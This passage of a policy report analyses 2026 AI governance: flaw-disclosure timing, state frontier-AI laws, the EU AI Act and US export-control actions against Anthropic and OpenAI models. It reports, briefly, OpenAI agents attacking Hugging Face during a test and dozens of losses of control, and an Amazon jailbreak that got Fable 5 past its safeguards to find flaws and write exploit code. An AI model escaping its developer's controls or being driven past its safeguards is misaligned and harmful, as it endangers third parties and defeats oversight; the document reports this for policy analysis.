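Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to repair. If finding and confirming a flaw takes three weeks and most users install the update within eight, the total is 13 weeks, well within a six-month lead. But six months is too short for a hospital that has to wait a year to replace an old scanner.

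The average also doesn't show how many flaws are still waiting to be repaired. If maintainers made the 97 known repairs in the six weeks after the launch and continued at that rate, they would need almost two years to repair the other 1,499 reported flaws. They have probably become faster since, partly because the same models can write repairs. But after a certain point, extending exclusive access only adds to the list of known flaws, and money for maintainers would do more good. Exclusive access would still have some benefit, because developers can keep using the model to check new code before they release it.

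Biological defenses are much slower. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, but authorization still came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the world waited another year or more for doses. Those scientists had a sequence to work from. Defenders can look for software flaws that already exist, but nobody can make a vaccine against a virus that an attacker has yet to design. More general preparations, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving ventilation, take years and depend little on early access to a particular model.

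A few months' head start is therefore a good reason to restrict cyber capabilities temporarily, but a poor reason to restrict biological ones. Vetted access can still make sense in biology because it lets legitimate researchers work while keeping the capability from attackers for as long as possible. The restriction would have no natural end date, and it would lose most of its value once a comparable open-weight model appeared.

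### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Weaknesses in cryptography are closer to biology in this respect. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5 that they had each found some, and explained that the problem lay in the underlying mathematics. An ordinary software update can't fix that, so organizations have to switch to different algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives them until the end of 2030 to switch their highest-priority systems. The two companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Even then, anyone who has already copied encrypted messages could try to read them later.

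In July Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details endangered nobody and let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack on HAWK was easy to check, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret key. The December findings concern algorithms in use, so it was sensible to treat them differently.

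The companies also told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, as a regulator would have wanted. But no law gave the public a say in how long the findings should stay secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks with officials had been going on since the summer and that the government asked the companies to pause this line of work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

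Secrecy also caused harm. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster switch without naming the affected algorithms. Without those details, rumors spread that the encryption protecting banks was already broken, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. By the weekend a US official was reassuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that "bank accounts are not being drained."

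On December 8 the cryptographer Paul Grubbs reported that Anthropic had barred all customers, including those it had vetted, from research on new ways to break widely used cryptography. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but those sessions may include much of the academic work in the field. Anthropic also conceded that its filters might block some number theory. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while universities and startups get none. Three days before Grubbs's report, Anthropic and OpenAI had defended their own testing by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That argument applies equally well to the research Anthropic now blocks.

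Outsiders can check very little of this. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat, but have not said which algorithms are affected or how badly. The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, the British center's chief technology officer, who called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

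Anthropic had already used a partial remedy in April, when it published a cryptographic hash of its notes on many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It reveals nothing useful about the text, but changing even one word would produce a different code. Once Anthropic publishes the notes, anyone can confirm that it had written them by April. The joint statement included no hash. If the companies had published one when they first told the government, outsiders could eventually have checked how long the companies had kept the secret, but not whether the danger was as limited as the companies said.

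## State laws and the EU AI Act

Lawmakers in California and New York voted to bar developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but California's governor vetoed the state's ban, and New York dropped its own before it was due to apply. Both states, and later Illinois, settled for laws that make developers disclose how they handle the risk. The European Union instead gave its executive, the European Commission, the power to act against individual models.

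### California's SB 1047

One sentence of SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model to the public if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The same test applied to the company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. It also applied to many copies altered by others, which would have mattered most for open-weight models.

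The bill's definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which was a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

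Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves.

Nobody had to approve a release in advance. The state attorney general could sue, and a court could order the developer to stop. If the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The court's power to stop a developer resembled an agency's power to block a release. But the developer could wait until 30 days after release to send the attorney general its risk assessment, and by then anyone could have copied an open-weight model.

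Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, as The Hill reported. He also feared that the bill would curtail useful innovation, and objected that it ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. His concern about innovation is a reason to cover fewer models, but the danger of small ones, which OpenAI's o1-mini had just illustrated, is a reason to cover more of them.

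### New York's bar and its removal

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under its terms, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing damage of $1 billion or more, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Developers also had to put safeguards in place before deployment. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called these duties "fundamentally different" from having to describe the risks.

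Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in early 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law does not bar deployment or require the yearly independent audit that was in an earlier version. New York made these changes mainly to match California's newer law, SB 53, so that developers would face similar rules in both states. Pressure from Washington may have contributed, since the White House had just issued an executive order against state AI laws when Hochul signed.

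### What "unreasonable" would mean in court

A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the act's original text left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation. A court would probably have started with negligence law. American judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947.

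Suppose, with invented figures, that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $500 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $50 million. A $20 million filter that halves the risk would prevent $25 million in expected losses, so releasing the model without it would be unreasonable. If the risk were only 1 in 20,000, the filter would prevent $12.5 million in expected losses, and the developer could reasonably omit it. Halving the risk estimate therefore changes the conclusion, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

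It is unclear whether a court could weigh a model's benefits. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk." In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures. Congress changed the law in 2016 so that the agency must ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. A very useful model with a small risk of catastrophe might be legal under the original approach but illegal under the 2016 one.

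SB 1047 gave courts more guidance. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a judge could consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risk. A developer can check most of this before release. But the prohibition was based on the risk, not the developer's care, so a court could perhaps have found that a careful developer had still released a model that was too dangerous.

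Some opponents claimed that the bill would require developers to prove that every possible use of a model was safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI Safety Bill* says that an earlier version required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care."

A developer would still have had trouble predicting a court's decision. SB 1047 required a state agency to publish yearly guidance, but the first edition was not due until January 2027, a year after fines could begin. Ordinary negligence law is fairly predictable because courts have decided thousands of cases about car crashes and wet floors. But there are few frontier developers, and a court might not hear its first case until after a catastrophe. A legislature could name tests that create a presumption in the developer's favor, though it would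 have to keep replacing them as models improved.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that vague and contradictory state laws may hold back AI development, because no company can afford to train a separate model for each state. This is plausible, but neither bar ever applied, so there is no record of either one preventing a beneficial release. The fines in SB 1047 were also modest. The maximum for a first violation was $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. A company expecting billions in sales would have worried more about a court order to stop, or damages if a disaster followed.

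A vague standard can also encourage releases, because a confident company will interpret "unreasonable" in its own favor. Developers that publish weights are probably the most likely to hold back, since they could not correct a misjudgment after release.

### Three disclosure laws

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, leaves the judgment about risk to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

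These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the law's threshold for catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

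According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended RAISE Act uses the same size thresholds and imposes similar duties. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state every two years and pay for the office that oversees them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that New York's financial regulator, which houses the office, may consider further reporting requirements.

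Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, becoming the first state to require an independent auditor to check large developers' compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards.

| Law | Bars unreasonably risky releases | Maximum fine | Takes effect |
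|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended before it applied |
| California SB 53 | No | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 (framework and audits January 1, 2028) |

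AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Mandatory transparency also gives legal force to promises that developers could previously drop without penalty.

But suppose a developer publishes a framework, follows it, reports its test results truthfully, and then releases a model that helps somebody cause a catastrophe. The release itself does not violate these laws. The developer has to report the incident, and victims can sue under ordinary liability law. The state can fine the developer for breaking its own framework, misleading the public or failing to report, but not for adopting a framework that allowed too much risk. An Illinois auditor might correctly find that the developer had fully complied.

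The laws list the subjects that a framework must address but set no minimum level of safety. They may even reward vague promises, because a developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards can hardly break its promise, unlike one that promises to withhold any model above a certain test score. SB 53 also lets a developer loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold published frameworks to minimum standards, which would make it harder for developers to comply by publishing a weak one.

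### California reconsiders

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different gap, in SB 53's incident reporting rules. About 700 of the company's AI agents attacked the site for two and a half days during a test, according to the state's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one apparently caused neither. The law's other definitions of a reportable incident might apply, but they are narrow too. SB 1047's incident reporting and shutdown duties might have helped, but its bar on release would not have helped much because it exempted reasonable testing.

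California sued OpenAI on November 16, mainly under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, quotes a legal fellow who calls the main claims "novel, untested legal arguments." The state alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

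Two days later, Newsom released recommendations for a stricter state law. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) says the deadline for reporting most incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

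SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to be able to shut down their models. The stronger plan he now favors would also let officials order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The legislature has not yet acted on it.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act does not require approval for general-purpose models either, but it gives the Commission more control than the American states have. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold for systemic risk. Developers can calculate this before training ends, so the Commission may hear of a model in time to act before the developer releases it or anyone downloads its weights. Article 55 requires developers of such models, including open-weight ones, to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models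 against theft and report serious incidents.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the office's scientific panel. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

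The EU AI Act's legal test is about as loose as SB 1047's "unreasonable risk." The Commission may request measures that are "necessary and appropriate," and it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it can demand safeguards on that ground. But the Act is less likely to surprise a developer than SB 1047, under which a company might have learned that its release was illegal only when the state sued. The AI Office can discuss its concerns with the company first, and the Commission can make the company's own commitments binding. The Commission can fine a developer directly for neglecting its duties under Article 55, but it can fine one for refusing to withdraw a model only after requesting the withdrawal.

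A withdrawal would still deprive European users of the model's benefits, and it could not retrieve published weights. The developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. Four months of enforcement is too little to show how readily the Commission would order a withdrawal, or how quickly it could.

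The AI Office also has to find out which models need its attention. OpenAI told it about the Hugging Face attack, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty to report depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act defines one by its result, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that exposes a few datasets may not qualify, even if it shows that a model can escape its developer's controls.

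## US government intervention in model releases in 2026

In June 2026, before the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August, the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Congress had passed no law for this purpose. Officials relied on export controls, which Congress designed for goods and technical information that cross a border, and on requests that the companies had good reason to grant.

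### An order that ruled out licensing

After Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April, the White House drafted an executive order on advanced AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI," referring to the agency that approves new medicines. President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

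The May draft invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order that Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days. Both versions disclaimed any licensing requirement, so the president did not give one up between May and June.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model before everyone else. The 30 days of early access end when those partners get the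 model, so the public may wait much longer. The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president probably could not have created one alone. An essay in Just Security argues that he would have needed an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped a permit system without one. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* still thought the order was a step toward licensing, and objected that most employees of AI companies lack the security clearance needed to learn how the "voluntary" system works. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found an existing statute it could use.

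### The letter of June 12

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it on June 9, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required it to get a license before giving Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed.

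The letter did not restrict American users, but they lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Even Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic had already vetted, would have been difficult to keep available, because American banks and software firms also employ foreign nationals. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) mentions that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably by making the order's drawbacks obvious to Americans.

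Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. He did not explain how those services would get the models or what they could do with them. Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood from officials that the concern was about a jailbreak.

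### Two accounts of one jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports Sacks's account of the government's side. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. By his account, officials used export controls reluctantly, because nothing else had worked.

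Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. After working on the evidence with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks, it gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. It named eight of these models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

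If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to the danger from models already on the market. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and a weaker model that matches Fable 5 on a few easy flaws may not match it on hard ones. Anthropic responds that thousands of hours of testing before the release produced no jailbreak that unlocked the model's hacking skills in general. It also reports that CAISI, the government's testing center, examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The public evidence favors Anthropic on the technical question, partly because the government has released so little of its own evidence.

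It is harder to tell who is right about the refusal. Anthropic's statement of June 12 does not mention an earlier request. The person who spoke to Reuters said the administration first contacted the company that day. If so, Anthropic may have had only hours to respond. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. One was whether Commerce had first invited the company to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and how long it had waited before issuing the order.

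The answer determines what rule other developers should draw from the case. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing models, since nobody can prevent every jailbreak. But Sacks's account implies that a company must fix a serious jailbreak once someone reports it, a milder rule that developers could accept. Lutnick's letter did not state either rule.

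### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for exports of goods, software and technology that are useful to foreign militaries. The department usually does this through published regulations, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a license for a certain transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered foreigners everywhere.

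Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds that public information about the models gives some factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners worldwide.

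The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. The rule fits Anthropic employees who work directly with the model weights much better than it fits ordinary users, who receive only answers while the weights stay on the company's servers.

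The Commerce Department itself had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and the cloud computing industry relies on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

The government could offer two arguments that a chat with Fable 5 is an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests that a model's answers might themselves count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Commerce could also argue that anyone with access can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts both arguments. The letter required a license for the models and did not mention particular answers.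 The regulations also exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing the program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 an export.

Rozenshtein considered the order plausible on its face but the facts unclear. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls its legal basis novel and uncertain. The essay's view seems more accurate for remote users, though Commerce would have a good case if it had restricted only the weights.

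Export law is also poorly suited to open-weight models, where a power to block release would be most valuable. The regulations generally exempt software that is already widely available. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced closed models on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule, and Reddie notes that the rule's licensing requirements had not covered open-weight models anyway. The government used its strongest tool on a model that the developer could patch or switch off at any time, and it might have had more trouble using that tool to stop somebody from publishing weights.

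### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

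Fable 5 stayed offline for a few days after the version with fewer safeguards came back, presumably because the government could choose who used that version. During those days, a foreign engineer at an approved company could use the less restricted model, while an American citizen at home could not use Fable 5. This is defensible as vetted access, but it has little to do with nationality, the basis of the original order.

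Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. According to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

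Anthropic's public promises were more detailed. It promised to give the government early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to assign staff and computing power to government testing and to notify officials of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway. But with its best product offline, it was in a weak position to bargain, and most of the promises go well beyond the jailbreak that started the dispute. They also resemble what the June 2 order had asked developers to do voluntarily.

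Anthropic addressed the jailbreak by training a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending software.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher the more it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, the more kinds of attack it helps with, the less work it takes to use, and the easier it is for others to discover. A regulator could use such a scale to say in advance what would justify a recall. The regulator would need to set the cut-off itself, because the scale would apply to models made by the companies drafting it.

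### OpenAI's limited preview

The day before Mythos 5's partial return, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model openly. On June 26 it instead offered it to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Customers first needed government clearance, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The limit applied to all three versions of the model, including Luna, which was designed to be fast and cheap.

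OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. It objected to the process as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government shut down its main competitor's best models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said the company had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. OpenAI released it to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

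This intervention went better than the action against Anthropic. Officials raised their concerns before anyone depended on the model, some defenders could use it in the meantime, and the delay was short. But the request came from two White House offices, the clearance came from talks with cabinet secretaries, and there was no published standard for what OpenAI had to change, so the next developer could learn very little from the case about how to get clearance.

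### The framework that only participants may read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. It then declined to disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

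A company outside the group therefore has to decide whether to volunteer for rules it hasn't read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from smaller developers that this favors their large competitors. Open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), although Nvidia, which supports open models, attended the August meetings. Leaving these developers out is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because nobody can reverse their releases.

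The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the framework and in September received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the records. By mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. In early November the news site The Information reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework.

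There are good reasons to keep the tests secret from attackers, and from developers who might train their models to do badly on them. But without revealing any test questions, the government could still publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision, how it chooses trusted partners and how a company can object.

### Licensing by another name

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although none would alone. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public may have it. On this view, the order against Anthropic is a threat to every other developer, which makes the framework voluntary in name only.

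The framework is not legally a license requirement, because a developer that ignored it and released its model would not break any law. To stop the release, the government would have to act against that particular model, as it would under a blocking power, and it might lose in court. In practice, OpenAI waited for permission, as companies do under approval regulation. Companies' reluctance to test the government's legally doubtful blocking power has turned it into something close to a license requirement.

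The government's influence has also spread beyond releases. Since the summer, officials have asked companies to pause research into weaknesses in cryptography, and they help Anthropic review applications for its least restricted cyber tier. The June order explicitly creates no permit requirement for developing or releasing models, but government requests can still be effective if companies worry about the consequences of refusing.

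Critics on the left and the right object to this for overlapping reasons. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, fears favoritism, such as a president naming his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, or holding back a competitor to a model his family has invested in. Nobody has shown that such favoritism has occurred, but secret rules would make it hard to detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or the reasons for any decision. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls the result a "shadow AI policy" from an administration that came into office promising to leave the industry alone.

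The suspicion of favoritism stems partly from a dispute earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products and forbidding defense contractors to do business with it. When the government imposed the export controls in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable capabilities.

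Retaliation is possible but unproven. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its model two weeks later, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic's model within three weeks. A request was enough for OpenAI because it had not yet launched its model, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was already public when the jailbreak came to light. A published standard would have made the charge of retaliation much easier to test, and would also have protected the government if the charge was false.

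The best defense of the June 12 order is that officials believed they had an emergency. Anthropic itself describes the model underlying Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a trusted company had shown that the model's safeguards were failing, and the developer would not act, officials could not reasonably have waited months for Congress. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent statutory process.

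That defense justifies the first few days better than the rest. An emergency can excuse sending a letter without reasons on a Friday evening, but it doesn't explain why the government could not publish even an outline of its reasons during the next two weeks.

### Speed, appeal and cost

The government removed two models from the world market within hours, while a conventional rule would have taken months. Reversing the decision took 18 days, which is also quick by the standards of most agencies. But the reversal depended on negotiation, with no deadline or stated criteria. The House members had to ask Lutnick what would persuade him to lift the controls and who in the administration would decide.

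Commerce could act quickly partly because nobody outside the department could check the decision first. The June 2 order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies, although a company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a suit filed on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court with little to overturn and the question of remote access unsettled.

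Anthropic's separate lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk shows how slow litigation is. The government acted in late February and early March. Months later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's evidence for its actions as "slim." A finding like that would come too late for most model releases. In June, Anthropic's only practical way to appeal was to keep talking to officials, which would have been harder for a startup without a large technical staff or a chief executive who attends G7 meetings.

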